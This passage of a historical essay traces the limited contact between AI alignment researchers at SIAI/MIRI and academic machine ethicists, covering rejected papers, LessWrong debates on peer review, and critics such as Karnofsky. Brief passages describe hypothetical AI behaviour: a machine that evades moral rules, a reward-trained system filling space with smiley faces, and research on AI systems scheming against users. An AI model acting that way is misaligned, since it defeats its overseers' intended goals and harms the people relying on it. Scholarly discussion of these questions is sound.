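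Hibbard's case gives little support to a simple version of the status explanation. He had a university post, and another AAAI symposium had accepted a paper of his in 2004. The machine ethics organisers also accepted the Utilibot paper from Cloos, who named no employer. The organisers may still have discounted Hibbard as a computer graphics specialist writing about moral philosophy, but nothing in the surviving review suggests that.

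Hibbard's explanation was that the symposium took too narrow a view of its subject. He complained that all the accepted papers about building ethical machines used logic, apart from Guarini's neural network, and that nobody considered reinforcement learning, which he regarded as the essence of intelligence. This was an exaggeration, because Cloos planned to use Bayesian networks and a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for reinforcement learning.

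Hibbard also found no serious discussion of what intelligent machines would do to society, such as putting almost everyone out of work. By his account, Selmer Bringsjord's paper discussed the technologist Bill Joy's warnings about the future only to rebut them. Hibbard knew of a second rejected paper on these practical questions, by "another well-known writer on AI ethics", whom he did not name. The organisers' reasons are not public. They may not have wanted papers on this theme, or both papers may have been weak.

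Hibbard posted the paper on his university web page, in a version dated July 2005. Kaj Sotala of MIRI and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy cited the web version in their survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2014). No machine ethicist is known to have cited it.

### Hibbard and the Singularity Institute

Alignment researchers paid much more attention to Hibbard, though at first they mostly disagreed with him. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), which he posted to the SL4 and AGI mailing lists, he wrote that SIAI ignored politics and trusted too much in the good intentions of AI researchers. He expected the most dangerous systems to belong to corporations and governments, which would build their own values into them. He also thought SIAI's guidelines left words such as "valid" and "good" so vague that a rich company could interpret them as it liked. SIAI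 replied and asked him to draft an enforceable regulation. In the long argument that followed on SL4, Hibbard accused SIAI of contempt for the democratic process.

Yudkowsky in turn criticised Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. In the blog post *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky noted that a peer-reviewed journal had published the proposal, and returned to his objection that such an AI would fill space with tiny smiley faces.

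Hibbard had answered a version of this objection in the paper that the symposium rejected. He thought it absurd to suppose that people would be better than a superintelligent machine at recognising human happiness. But Yudkowsky's objection is about the machine's goals. If training had taught it to value smiles, the machine might make smiling dolls even though it knew they were not happy.

In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky used the 2001 article as an example of technical failure. Hibbard (2006) objected in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning in general with one kind of neural network. Hibbard also asked him to discuss newer work and pointed him to the 2005 paper.

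By 2012 Hibbard was a research associate of SIAI. He presented two papers on safe AI at that year's AGI conference, and SIAI gave one of them a prize. MIRI later interviewed him about his book on the subject in *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, where he mentioned the 2015 AAAI workshop on AI and ethics. He had tried to join machine ethics but ended up in alignment, despite years of criticising that field's main institute. A mailing list probably made this easier than a symposium did, since his critics on SL4 had to answer him in public and he could keep replying.

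### SIAI's papers for machine ethicists

SIAI's clearest attempt to address machine ethicists was a pair of three-page papers from 2009. Carl Shulman of SIAI, who had studied philosophy and law, was the first author, with Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton. They took both papers to the Asia-Pacific Computing and Philosophy Conference at the University of Tokyo, part of a series where philosophers and computer scientists already met.

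In the first, *Machine ethics and superintelligence* (2009), Shulman and his co-authors observed that machine ethicists usually assume a machine less capable than a person, which designers improve step by step within a human society. They described some of the problems that arise when this assumption fails. In the second, *Which consequentialism?* (2009), they argued that theories which judge actions by their consequences give different answers on many points where people's intuitions also conflict, and concluded that machine ethics needed to draw on moral psychology.

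The second paper discusses a difficulty that Wallach, Allen and Smit had raised, and uses Moor's term "full ethical agents". So at least some people at SIAI had read machine ethics by 2009 and could discuss it using its terms. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the training explanation.

Both papers appeared in the conference proceedings, but it is unclear how carefully anyone reviewed them. A LessWrong post from 2012, *Three new papers on AI risk*, lists five peer-reviewed publications by SIAI's research fellows and associates from 2000 to 2011, and neither conference paper is among them. SIAI may not have thought the conference's reviewing counted as peer review, or the list may be incomplete.

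Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm cited both papers three years later, but they worked at SIAI too. Machine ethicists could easily have missed six pages in the proceedings of a regional conference, so a lack of citations from them would be weak evidence that they disliked the argument.

Muehlhauser and Helm made a more substantial attempt. They had arrived at SIAI as interns in April 2011, and Muehlhauser soon became its executive director. Neither had a university post. On 18 November 2011, the website of *Singularity Hypotheses*, a forthcoming Springer volume, included the abstract of their chapter, *The Singularity and Machine Ethics* (2011). The chapter was published as *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012).

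In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm ask readers to imagine a genie that will enforce any moral theory it is given, literally and throughout the universe. They argue that every theory they try would lead to disaster, and recommend looking instead for the values people would have on reflection, as Yudkowsky had proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.

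Several of the proposals they reject came from people at the 2005 symposium. They doubt that Powers's rules of duty would make a powerful machine safe, because it could find ways around the rules. They also reject the programs by McLaren, Guarini, and Rzepka and Araki that learn ethics from examples. They compare these programs to a neural network in a well-known story, which seemed to recognise tanks hidden among trees. All the photographs with tanks had been taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. A machine that learned ethics from cases might likewise learn an incidental feature of its examples.

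The machine ethicists had designed their programs for much weaker machines, so none of them had set out to pass this test. But Muehlhauser and Helm also cite machine ethicists in support of their argument. They quote the Andersons' remark that a program leaves no room for vagueness, and they cite *Moral Machines* on how even a single rule can conflict with itself. They also quote the advice of Moor, one of the four editors of the book in which their paper appeared, that "more powerful machines need more powerful machine ethics."

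Muehlhauser first posted the chapter on LessWrong as *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, ‘The Singularity and Machine Ethics’*. Readers there suggested examples, and one approved of the term "superoptimizer", which the chapter uses instead of "superintelligence". The book's reviewers then sent comments. Muehlhauser said that he used the comments he found useful, ignored the rest and ended up with a significantly better paper.

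This is evidence against the status explanation, because two people without academic posts got a criticism of machine ethics past reviewers chosen by academics, including a founder of the field. The evidence is limited because the editors had planned a book about the singularity and could hardly object to the topic. For the same reason, the chapter reached readers interested in the singularity more reliably than readers interested in care robots. The legal scholar John Danaher did respond to it. His article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) examined the chapter's objections to programming ethics from the top down and to learning it from cases.

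### The article for Communications of the ACM

Muehlhauser also wrote a short article with Nick Bostrom for *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Computer scientists in every specialism read the magazine, so the article could have taken the alignment argument well beyond philosophy.

Muehlhauser wrote on LessWrong in 2012 that the magazine might reject the article because it was too philosophical and had no space to answer all the common objections. He said the authors might then publish it somewhere else. Whether the magazine rejected it or they withdrew it first is not public.

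"Why We Need Friendly AI", presumably the same article, appeared in December 2013. MIRI announced it as a paper in *Think: Philosophy for Everyone*, a Cambridge University Press journal for general readers. In seven pages, Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that humans will not always be the most intelligent agents on Earth, and ask what will happen to us then and how we can prepare.

If Muehlhauser's report is right, the problem was a poor fit between the argument and the venue. An argument that is too philosophical for a computing magazine may suit a philosophy journal well, and Bostrom's position at Oxford did not solve this problem. The gap between the fields also affects short articles more than long ones, because an author writing for readers who don't already accept the premises has to answer the common objections and may run out of room.

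The move to *Think* gave the article a different audience, and machine ethicists were slow to respond to it. A citation index lists twenty works that cite it, only five of them from before 2020. Of those five, four are about the risks of AI or other catastrophes and one is an engineering article on medical devices implanted under the skin. In 2020, more than six years after the article appeared, Robert James Boyles and Jeremiah Joven Joaquin published a reply arguing that friendly AIs would not be so friendly. It appeared in *AI & Society*, where Susan Leigh Anderson had published her work on Asimov's laws.

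### Yampolskiy's criticism of machine ethics

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was more openly critical of machine ethics. He belonged partly to both communities, since he had also been a visiting fellow at SIAI. He subtitled one of his papers "Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach". He presented it at a conference on the philosophy of AI in 2011, and Springer published it in the conference volume in 2013.

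Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, a research associate of SIAI, made the case at greater length in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). They argue that rules and moral codes will not restrain a machine much more intelligent than people, because it can get around them. They propose a new engineering discipline for giving machines human-friendly values and, preferably, proving mathematically that the machines will keep those values as they improve themselves.

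Referees for the philosophy journal *Topoi* accepted Yampolskiy and Fox's paper, although it opens with the claim that the rapid growth of research on machine ethics "has not brought real progress". Yampolskiy and Fox complain that most papers in the field do little more than argue about which traditional school of ethics to put into machines. The 2005 symposium doesn't fit this description well, because six of its fourteen identifiable papers presented a program or a design for one. Their claim that machine ethicists mostly discussed machines at or below the human level was better supported, but the Andersons had limited their work in this way on purpose.

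Yampolskiy and Fox disagreed with machine ethics partly about what a good machine would be like. Susan Leigh Anderson wanted machines that could work out the right action from an ethical theory. Yampolskiy and Fox did not want a machine that deliberates about right and wrong and reaches uncertain conclusions. They also thought little of the moral Turing test that Allen, Varner and Zinser discussed, because a machine could predict people's answers to moral questions without having any motive to act on them.

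They had read much of the work they criticised. In their first paragraph they cite Allen, Wallach, Moor, the Andersons, Hall, McDermott and others, and they list Friendly AI alongside roboethics and machine morals as a name for work on the ethics and safety of machines. They considered all of this one field and thought most of it was working on the wrong problem.

A LessWrong commenter also criticized the paper in 2012, worrying that the review boards it recommends for AI research might only slow down the scientists who obeyed them and let others build the technology first. The commenter also thought it naive to expect that nobody would demand rights for machines. No one in that discussion took up the paper's criticism of machine ethics, the part most relevant to the journal's readers.

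The paper was easier to find than the others. Like Yampolskiy's survey with Sotala, it is a core article in KTH's "machine ethics" class. Its publication in a philosophy journal probably helped, because other philosophers of technology could find it through the usual indexes and cite it without justifying a reference to a website.

Sotala and Yampolskiy published the survey in *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. The journal received it on 15 April 2014, accepted it on 13 November and published it with free access on 19 December, much faster than "Cheating Death in Damascus" was published. Sotala's affiliation with MIRI was evidently no obstacle. Few machine ethicists would have looked for a survey of their subject in a physics journal, but it still became central to the class, so papers in unusual venues were not always neglected.

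Some later machine ethicists treated Yampolskiy's subject as part of their own field. Arvan's *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* cites 2020 work by Yampolskiy and calls the problem of keeping AI under human control a famous issue in machine ethics. Allen, Wallach and Smit had dismissed the danger of losing that control in 2006.

### Machine ethicists in alignment's venues

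Machine ethicists did less to reach alignment researchers. Wallach spoke at SIAI's Singularity Summit in 2007, and Moor helped edit *Singularity Hypotheses*. But there is no known example from before 2020 of a leading machine ethicist writing a report for SIAI or posting regularly on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Hall comes closest to being an exception, because alignment researchers read and cited his work, but he had always shared their expectations about very intelligent machines.

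*Moral Machines*, by Wallach and Allen, touches on Friendly AI but is mostly about machines that engineers might build fairly soon. The compiler of the AI risk bibliography still included it, and alignment researchers evidently found it useful. It is much less clear whether Wallach and Allen found anything useful in SIAI's reports.

Status offers a simple explanation for the imbalance. SIAI could gain credibility from a chapter in a Springer book, but a philosopher gained nothing professionally from a LessWrong post, however many votes it received. This difference could have kept the exchange mostly one-way even if the two groups respected each other equally, whereas the usual explanation is that academics looked down on outsiders.

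### Rejection and its missing records

The one certain rejection among these cases went to an author at a university, and the possible rejection at *Communications of the ACM* involved an Oxford philosopher. Muehlhauser and Helm, who had no academic posts, had their chapter accepted. This is the opposite of what the status explanation would predict, but there are too few papers to show that status was unimportant. The surviving objections concern argument, length and suitability.

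SIAI's record in 2012 also suggests that referees had not been the main obstacle. Its fellows and associates had five peer-reviewed publications in the twelve years to 2011, and in 2012 *Three new papers on AI risk* counted eight more, published or forthcoming. Publishers' delays pushed four of the eight into the following year, but other papers took their place. This quick rise is easier to explain if SIAI had previously submitted little. Growing academic interest in the singularity probably also helped, and most of the new papers went to venues already open to the subject.

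A paper could be accepted for publication and still find few readers in the other field. Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter appeared in a book about the singularity, and Shulman and his colleagues' papers appeared in a small set of proceedings. These works may have been neglected partly because they were minor publications, since most papers get few citations. Showing that machine ethicists ignored them because of who wrote them would require a comparison with equally obscure papers by machine ethicists.

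Rejected papers are much harder to study than accepted ones, which are easy to find because MIRI keeps copies on its website. Hibbard's case is known only because he was angry enough to publish the review, and the trouble at *Communications of the ACM* only because Muehlhauser mentioned it in a forum comment. An author who agreed with the referees would have had no reason to do either. The known cases therefore overrepresent successes, and the failures among them come disproportionately from people who felt wronged or liked to discuss their work in public.

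Attempts to cross in the other direction, from machine ethics to alignment, would have left even fewer traces. A machine ethicist who posted on LessWrong and got no response would not have received a rejection letter, and one who read a few threads and decided not to post would have left no record.

Even the best-documented rejection, Hibbard's, is hard to interpret, because AAAI lists the nineteen papers that the symposium's organisers accepted in 2005 but not how many they rejected. If they rejected half of what they received, his experience was ordinary, but if they rejected only his paper and the one by the writer he did not name, they probably did not want papers on the subject.

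## What participants and observers said about academia and peer review

The best evidence of why alignment researchers left papers unsubmitted is what they told each other about publishing. They argued about it on LessWrong in 2011 and 2012, sometimes with machine ethics in mind. People tend to give reasons that suit them, and a researcher without a degree may prefer to say that journals are slow rather than that they would reject the work. But the participants checked some of one another's claims, and one of them changed his mind twice.

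### The case for journals

Luke Muehlhauser started the argument in early 2011, shortly before he joined SIAI as an intern. He had left an IT job, was writing a paper and a book on Friendly AI, and by his own estimate had read about 80% of the literature on machine ethics. He thought that on the most important questions the field had not caught up with Yudkowsky's thinking from around 2001, though he added that it had made valuable contributions.

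Muehlhauser held SIAI partly responsible. He wrote that, unlike almost every other research institute of its age, it had no publications in established peer-reviewed journals. (SIAI later counted a few, so he was either mistaken or applying a stricter standard.) Staying out of journals let SIAI's researchers work faster, because they could skip a literature he considered mostly useless to them. It also made their work easy for machine ethicists to miss. His example was Gert-Jan Lokhorst, a researcher interested in the same questions, who might never have heard of Yudkowsky, or might not risk time on work that had not been peer-reviewed.

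One reader doubted this explanation because Time magazine had mentioned SIAI's plan to build a Friendly AI, and a curious machine ethicist could have looked it up. Muehlhauser answered that academics always have more to read than time allows, and that peer review is a useful filter. If he was right, peer review could have kept the literatures apart even if referees rejected no papers, because academics would have ignored work that had not passed peer review.

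He also expected journal publication to help SIAI with donors who knew the difference between a conference paper and a journal article, and to make it look less like a cult. He thought its staff would spend less time explaining why nobody should simply program an AI to maximise human happiness. He hoped journals would bring in criticism, since some of it would be valid.

Muehlhauser treated machine ethics and Friendly AI as one subject. He listed four journals that usually published it: *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, *Minds and Machines*, *Ethics and Information Technology* and *AI & Society*. He named Yudkowsky among its leading researchers, alongside the Andersons, Allen, Wallach, Moor and Torrance.

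The easiest way to get published, he wrote, was to be a respected academic with a long record at a major university, and the next easiest was to find a co-author who was one. But most of his advice was about things an outsider could learn. He told authors to use the field's style and vocabulary, cite its literature, send drafts to the philosophers they discuss, and start with less prestigious journals. He thought the only way to learn the style was to read hundreds of articles. He had never published in a philosophy journal himself, and said this was largely because he hadn't tried.

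### Rewriting "Coherent Extrapolated Volition"

To show what a journal would want, Muehlhauser imagined that it was 2004 and he and Yudkowsky were preparing "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" for submission. He stressed that Yudkowsky had not written the essay for a journal.

They would first have to describe the topic in terms other researchers recognised, as the problem of designing an AI's goals so that it behaves ethically. By Muehlhauser's count, about two dozen works on this problem existed in 2004, under names such as "artificial morality" and "computational ethics". In the paper, they would cite these works, choose one of the names and define it.

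The next problem was the word "volition", which Yudkowsky had introduced with the example of a man who asks for box A when the diamond he wants is in box B. A philosopher would say that the man wants the diamond as an end and box A only as a means, and is wrong about where the diamond is. Muehlhauser thought a journal would expect the paper to use one version of philosophers' existing vocabulary for informed desires, or to explain why a new word was needed.

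"Extrapolation" was a more serious problem, because Yudkowsky used the word for two different things. One was correcting a mistake like the one about the boxes. The other was working out what people would want if, among other changes, they "had grown up farther together". Correcting the mistake leaves the man wanting the diamond, while a different upbringing might make him stop caring about diamonds. Someone could accept that an AI should correct people's factual errors and still object to its acting on desires they do not have. Muehlhauser thought merging the two ideas without justification would definitely keep the paper out of mainstream journals.

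He also made the smaller points that a philosopher would write of uncertainty and inconsistency where Yudkowsky wrote of "spread" and "muddle", and that a paper claiming human wishes are complicated should cite neuroscience rather than rely on readers' intuitions.

The essay also did not answer the standard objections to such theories. Wei Dai, a LessWrong participant who had worked on cryptography, searched for the terms Muehlhauser had supplied and found that philosophers had already raised some of his own objections to Yudkowsky's proposal. This is a small example of the reinvention that Juric and colleagues later warned about. A referee in 2004 could have pointed Yudkowsky to the same literature. Muehlhauser did not know whether the proposal could overcome the objections, and said he had tried to read the essay several times without fully understanding it.

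Muehlhauser's exercise is good evidence for the training explanation, although it covers only one essay and he never sent a rewritten version to a referee. Almost all the changes he wanted were things philosophy students learn to do, and none required Yudkowsky to give up his conclusions.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agreed that the essay needed rewriting but did not agree that it belonged in a journal. He suggested that anyone who published the ideas in a philosophy journal would have to write a separate essay for people who wanted to understand them, including the philosophers. He had tried to read a paper on informed desires by the philosopher David Sobel, which Muehlhauser had recommended, but gave up after a couple of pages. He did not want Friendly AI to become a subject in which people gained prestige by being hard to read.

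He wrote that philosophers "are not the actual audience", which was the general public and competent AGI researchers. He thought SIAI could probably ignore anything philosophers wrote for each other. He would also reject any work that did not assume naturalism, roughly the view that ethics is about facts of the natural world, because he thought nobody could turn such work into a computer program.

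Several machine ethicists had already written programs, so they would have met a demand for them more easily than Sobel. But few people in the discussion seemed to think their work was worth much of Yudkowsky's time. One participant joked that he should not have to read through the field when 30% of its papers were about how duty-based ethics would save the day.

Muehlhauser agreed that Sobel's paper was badly written, but said he generally found academic philosophy easier to follow than Yudkowsky's essay. Another participant agreed with him. Muehlhauser also argued that AGI researchers read *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and *Minds and Machines*, so journals would reach the audience Yudkowsky wanted. He offered no evidence for this, and machine ethicists had made the most use of those two journals for work on ethical machines.

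Yudkowsky also gave a more practical reason, which was that nobody at SIAI except Shulman and himself could write such papers. He was busy with a book, and he was not sure that this subject was Shulman's highest priority. SIAI might get papers by hiring a professor to supervise a postdoctoral researcher, he said, but that would not be easy either.

Yudkowsky probably did not adopt his low opinion of the philosophical literature to excuse a shortage of staff who could contribute to it. In 2004, well before Muehlhauser urged him to publish, he had already called arguments about what a Friendly AI should value a distraction. His institute did have an obvious motive for deciding that it didn't need philosophy papers, since it couldn't produce them.

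### The case against journals

By 12 April 2011 Muehlhauser had posted four arguments for the other side, in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. Articles on websites, he argued, seemed to have attracted more attention and done more good than journal articles. Journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise. They also had to get past biased reviewers and journals' dislike of novelty. Finally, it was easier to do as Shulman was doing, and collaborate with and influence established academics who had already dealt with these problems. When a reader asked for a fuller argument, Muehlhauser said he probably would not write one.

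Readers' comments weakened the first reason. Some pointed out that Bostrom's preprints, one of Muehlhauser's examples, presumably appeared in journals later. Another reported that both of Yudkowsky's chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* had more citations on Google Scholar than his online introduction to Bayesian reasoning, even though the chapters were much newer. Google Scholar favours the chapters because it mostly counts citations by people who write papers, but those were the readers SIAI lacked.

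There was also evidence that a web report could reach philosophers. In a dissertation at Rutgers, which has one of the highest-ranked philosophy departments, Evan Williams named John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and the web report *Creating Friendly AI* as inspirations. According to a commenter who had read the dissertation, Williams discussed *Creating Friendly AI* at the greatest length.

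Another commenter defended peer review, arguing that a paper sent back with detailed criticism is usually much better by the time it is published. Review also discourages authors from misdescribing their opponents or citing previous work selectively. Readers who know a subject well can check for these problems themselves, but everyone else benefits from knowing that a referee has done so.

Participants then discussed whether an outsider could succeed without journals. Grigori Perelman had posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous mathematical problem, on arXiv and never sent it to a journal. One participant wondered whether anyone would have noticed if Perelman had been unknown. Another cited Srinivasa Ramanujan, the largely self-taught Indian mathematician, and found it striking that he had contacted only three mathematicians before one took him seriously. Someone else asked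 how many people like Ramanujan had given up first. Nobody could say, and the same lack of evidence makes it hard to judge how often academics ignored alignment researchers because they lacked credentials.

A participant also paraphrased a speaker at a sceptics' conference as saying that people who have not passed peer review almost certainly can't, even if they claim to have better things to do. SIAI could therefore lose standing by not submitting papers as well as by having them rejected.

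### Papers as a way to be noticed

By 20 June 2012 Muehlhauser was SIAI's executive director and no longer agreed with either of his earlier posts. He explained his new position in reply to Alyssa Vance, who had argued on LessWrong that academic papers were a terrible way to discuss ideas. Vance complained that papers took months or years to appear, were rarely available to people outside universities and had hardly any readers. Vance also thought academia rewarded conformity, and pointed out that neither the LessWrong community nor its ideas had come from academia.

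Muehlhauser agreed that papers were a bad way to discuss Friendly AI, and said that almost all of SIAI's discussion took place in conversations, emails and forums instead. The day before, he had talked for three hours with Yudkowsky, Christiano and Salamon. He said they covered more ground than a 20-page paper could, because they shared a lot of background that nobody had written up.

He said SIAI wrote papers for other purposes. Busy people used peer review to decide what to read, and a paper could answer a newcomer's questions without a personal conversation. Papers showed outsiders that SIAI could do serious research, and gave it prestige with people whose opinion it cared about. Writing them also forced him to be clear and give references. When he listed these purposes, he noticed that he had not thought to include producing original research.

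Vance doubted that the lack of peer review was what put people off SIAI. He argued that academic prestige came mainly from elite universities, and most people at SIAI had no connection with one, so academics who objected to the lack of peer review might not have taken SIAI seriously anyway. Muehlhauser replied that many of the people he wanted to reach would not check an author's university. He thought his own "The Singularity and Machine Ethics" looked much less like the work of a crank than *Creating Friendly AI*, although none of the authors had an elite post. Neither had good evidence on whether status mattered more than presentation. Muehlhauser was still collecting examples of people whom papers had brought in, and he named only two, Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny. Both had come through an article by Bostrom, who had an elite post.

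They also disagreed about how much work a journal required. Vance had just spoken to a graduate student who had spent hundreds of hours over a year trying to publish one paper. Muehlhauser answered that students accept this because their careers depend on their advisers and on particular journals. He said SIAI's researchers did not depend on them, and would go elsewhere if a journal wanted 30 hours of revisions they thought useless.

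Two readers with academic backgrounds thought Vance had misunderstood how academics work. One, a psychologist, said that academics do not use papers to share ideas quickly. The other said that they discuss drafts, and publish so that others have a stable version to refer to. Muehlhauser had likewise said that new fields always develop in conversation before they reach journals. If so, the two communities differed more in whether they had a reason to write up their ideas than in how they discussed them.

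In both 2011 and 2012, Muehlhauser included credibility and less time spent repeating explanations among his reasons for publishing. In 2011 he also hoped that journals would help academics make progress on Friendly AI, but in 2012 he said that almost all the research happened outside papers. SIAI still preferred informal discussion when it began to publish more under Muehlhauser, so a lack of staff time and skill had probably held it back more than principle had.

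### Critics of SIAI's standing

Other critics thought SIAI was largely responsible for its own reputation. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a LessWrong post, blamed "uncredible claims" by SIAI's staff, particularly Yudkowsky, for making people suspicious of the whole subject. It argued that people distrust anyone who seems to want more status than they deserve, and may then avoid that person's cause too. The complaint was about how Yudkowsky presented himself rather than his lack of a degree.

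In another LessWrong thread, someone asked SIAI's new director what he would do about its lack of rigour, and claimed that essentially no academics thought it was doing high-quality research. A supporter called this an exaggeration and said that David Chalmers considered SIAI's work on decision theory a major advance, but was frustrated that SIAI had not done more to communicate it to philosophers. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that Chalmers was more troubled by SIAI's poor communication than by its credentials. The supporter conceded that nobody on SIAI's staff had a doctorate. Secrecy also came up in the thread as a reason for SIAI's low output, since Yudkowsky was reluctant to release work that might help people build AGI. This was several years before MIRI made secrecy a general policy.

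The most detailed criticism came in 2012 from Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he explained why GiveWell would not recommend donating to the institute. He found its arguments weak and its endorsements unimpressive. As far as he knew, neither of its two famous supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, had publicly agreed with its specific views. The institute published little for the size of its staff, who seemed to him busier with LessWrong posts and with teaching people to reason better.

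He also thought SIAI avoided tests it might fail. He suggested that it seek better endorsements or invent something outsiders would recognise as impressive, preferably something it could sell. He did not suggest submitting papers to journals, and described "publish more papers" as a very vague goal. He thought SIAI too often explained disagreement by assuming its critics were less rational, and that it was too selective about whose feedback it took seriously.

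One of Karnofsky's objections shows a weakness of online review. He pointed out that Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but has no goal of its own that would give it a reason to trick the user. He thought a very advanced AI could work the same way, as a tool that gives answers and leaves people to act on them, and that this would be much safer than an AI that acts by itself. He could find no public argument from SIAI against the idea. Yudkowsky had discussed something close to it in a blog post, where two commenters, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, seemed to have a similar idea, but Karnofsky thought the discussion had settled nothing. The blog's readers had raised a good objection, as a referee might have, but they could not make Yudkowsky answer it before he published more.

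Muehlhauser read a draft of Karnofsky's complaints and generally agreed, saying they were either correct or ones that SIAI had not answered in clear writing. He and Yudkowsky had both posted longer responses by September. Karnofsky said he greatly enjoyed Yudkowsky's writing, and he found SIAI's new leaders more open than their predecessors. Karnofsky was deciding where donors should send their money, so his doubts do not show how a philosophy journal's reviewers would have judged the same work.

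### What machine ethicists said

Machine ethicists said much less about the separation. Michael Anderson's recollections and Allen's criticism of believers in the singularity help explain why machine ethicists avoided the topic of superintelligence. But no leading machine ethicist is known to have said publicly before 2020 whether they had read SIAI's reports and why they rarely cited them.

Most of the testimony comes from alignment researchers, who debated their publishing habits on a public website that preserved the discussions. Machine ethicists presumably discussed theirs in offices and at conferences. They also had less to explain, since universities expect professors to publish in journals. The record therefore contains many guesses by alignment researchers about what academics thought of them, but very little from the academics themselves.

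### Later accounts from alignment researchers

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a piece of journalism from late 2025, quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at Montreal, who said that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. These attitudes reflect a kind of low status, but it was the status of the alignment community and its beliefs, so a Berkeley professor who held those beliefs might have met the same suspicion. Neither Krueger nor Saphra was talking about machine ethicists.

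Krueger had also asked alignment researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. Transformer reports that in 2023 he listed their common answers as being that they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Yudkowsky had given similar answers about philosophy papers in 2011, saying that philosophers were not the audience, that almost nobody at SIAI could write for them and that he had a book to finish. By 2023 the field had far more money and many more people with technical training, so SIAI's lack of credentials in 2011 cannot fully explain these answers.

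In *Publish or perish*, Krueger urged alignment researchers to make their work easier for academics to understand. One commenter replied that preparing results for a conference would at least halve the amount of research done on some projects, especially if it affected the choice of topic. The commenter thought good ideas would reach academics anyway, through people such as Krueger who already worked in universities. Muehlhauser's fourth reason of 2011 had relied on the same kind of intermediary. In an interview, *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination*, Krueger said that machine learning researchers and people worried about existential risk did not understand or appreciate each other's perspective.

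Differences in vocabulary have lasted too. In *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026), Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced plans for a peer-reviewed journal, arguing that forums avoid the delays of academic publishing but generally give up certified quality and institutional legitimacy. A reader told them that phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" might make other academics feel that the announcement was not meant for them. The reply was that the founders tended to talk that way and would work on it.

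Another reader asked whether the journal would take very speculative philosophy. The founders were cautious, because seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new technical journal. The reader suggested Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, as one worth submitting. So even a journal run by people sympathetic to alignment might be a poor fit for some early alignment work.

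### A study of the community from outside

Researchers outside the alignment community have only recently begun to study how it produces knowledge. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, and Princeton colleagues including Klaudia Jaźwińska and Amy Winecoff studied how social, intellectual and organisational practices hold the AI safety community together. They published *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in the online journal First Monday in 2024.

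Ahmed described the method on the Overthink podcast, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. The team started with the recipients of grants from the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried had set up with money from his cryptocurrency business before it collapsed in 2022. They then examined four kinds of activity: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

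Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. These groups included effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and people concerned with existential risk. The community's recruitment and research supported each other. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, join a forum, take a job at an AI company and then read safety papers on the same forum.

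Ahmed told Overthink that members had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, though some came from philosophy and physics. They shared a small set of books and blogs. This suggests that the training explanation need not depend on university departments, because people with different degrees could have learned much the same things about alignment from LessWrong and Bostrom, which machine ethicists with the same degrees would not have done. Ahmed also observed that people posted research on forums without peer review and built on it very quickly, because they believed the problem was urgent.

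Ahmed met members of the community for years as a graduate student at Berkeley. In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, she remembered them as a tight cluster who attended academic and industry events but were not part of the mainstream. Her account agrees with Krueger's and covers at least part of the period before the fund existed.

The study itself is weaker evidence about that period. It started from a list of grants from 2022, and people who received money from the same fund were likely to be connected. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth. They mention a contrast with AI ethics, meaning work on present harms, so the study cannot show whether machine ethicists were any less close-knit. Ahmed was not neutral either, since she regarded much of the concern about extinction as speculation and hype.

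Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, announced a second study alongside the first. In it, the Princeton team asked alignment researchers what they did each day and how they could tell they were making progress. In 2025 another group compared research on AI systems that scheme against their users with the studies of ape language 50 years earlier, in which researchers had read too much into their animals' behaviour. According to Transformer, the group worried that a small, overlapping set of authors who expected dangerous AI would be prone to the same mistake.

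Critics of AI safety also had trouble with peer review. Jenna Burrell, who edited the First Monday issue with Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that several of its papers could not get published elsewhere, and that a conference had rejected one of hers. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had often found the papers too negative about the AI community. The editors had the contributors review one another's work, which Metcalf called a supportive process. Alignment researchers had done something similar when they expected outside referees to dislike their subject.

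A LessWrong post containing the abstract and introduction of Ahmed and colleagues' paper received three short comments. One reader said the text was hard to read and its main point hard to find. The poster explained that the paper was someone else's, and the third comment was about formatting.

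## What happened when both groups used the same venues

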